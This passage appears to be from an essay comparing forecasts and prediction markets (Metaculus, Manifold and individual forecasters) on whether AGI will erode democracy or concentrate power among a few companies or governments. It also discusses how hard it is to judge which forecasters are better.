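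*Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?* (will_aldred, 2024) had an estimate of 13%, most naturally read as the share of the world's people who would live in liberal democracies. According to a related question on the site, 1.09 billion people lived in liberal democracies in 2025, which is also about 13%. On that reading, forecasters expected AGI to leave the spread of democracy almost unchanged.

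Questions on betting sites are less clearly defined. In Manifold's play-money market *Will AGI lead to a utopia where all of people's needs are met*, traders gave 60% to utopia and 31% to the concentration of power "in the hands of few". One commenter called the question "ridiculously vague", and another pointed out that globalisation had brought both kinds of result at once. AI could likewise meet everyone's needs while a few people made all the decisions. A second Manifold market, *Impact of AI has significantly, and discontinuously, increased the concentration of power or wealth*, pays out only if its judge thinks this has clearly happened, so traders also have to predict the judge's opinion.

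### Where the forecasters disagree

These forecasts are most useful for finding out what people disagree about:

| Forecast | Event | Time and conditions | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from power centralisation | By 2030, without new safeguards | 18% |
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future | If superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved | 23% |
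| Metaculus | One AI company dominates the world economy | Five years after AGI, if humans survive | 6% |
| Forum simulation's author | Ten or fewer entities irreversibly hold over 60% of economic power | Within 20 years | 55% to 65% |

nonplus gives 8% to routes that involve only company leaders, which is close to the 6% on Metaculus, so they may hardly disagree about companies. Most of nonplus's other 15 points involve heads of government, and neither of the two Metaculus questions about companies covers those. Asking forecasters about heads of government directly would show whether there is any real disagreement.

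nonplus expects governments to stop companies that become too powerful, while in the simulation the companies make the governments' laws useless. Researchers can look for evidence on which is right. The June withdrawal supports nonplus, and what Congress does with AI laws once fewer people are watching will test for elite capture.

Forecasters read the same wage data and studies of police cameras as everyone else, so treating their forecasts as separate evidence would count some of that evidence twice. Agreement between forecasters also doesn't show that they are right. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, two AI forecasting systems gave 7% and 8.8% on a public-health question about 2040, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. They could all be wrong for the same reason, and nobody can check until 2040.

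Even knowing the outcome would reveal little about which forecasters were better. Suppose one person gives an event a 6% chance, another gives it 23%, and it doesn't happen. The first gave this result a 94% chance and the second 77%, so it favours the first by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1. Comparing forecasters reliably takes a record on many questions, and extreme concentration of power can add at most one outcome to that record.

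Questions with earlier deadlines can provide part of that record. In late 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 20% chance that the US government would take control of an American AI company or project before 2029. This question is directly relevant to whether power will concentrate through heads of government, and its answer will be known in just over two years.
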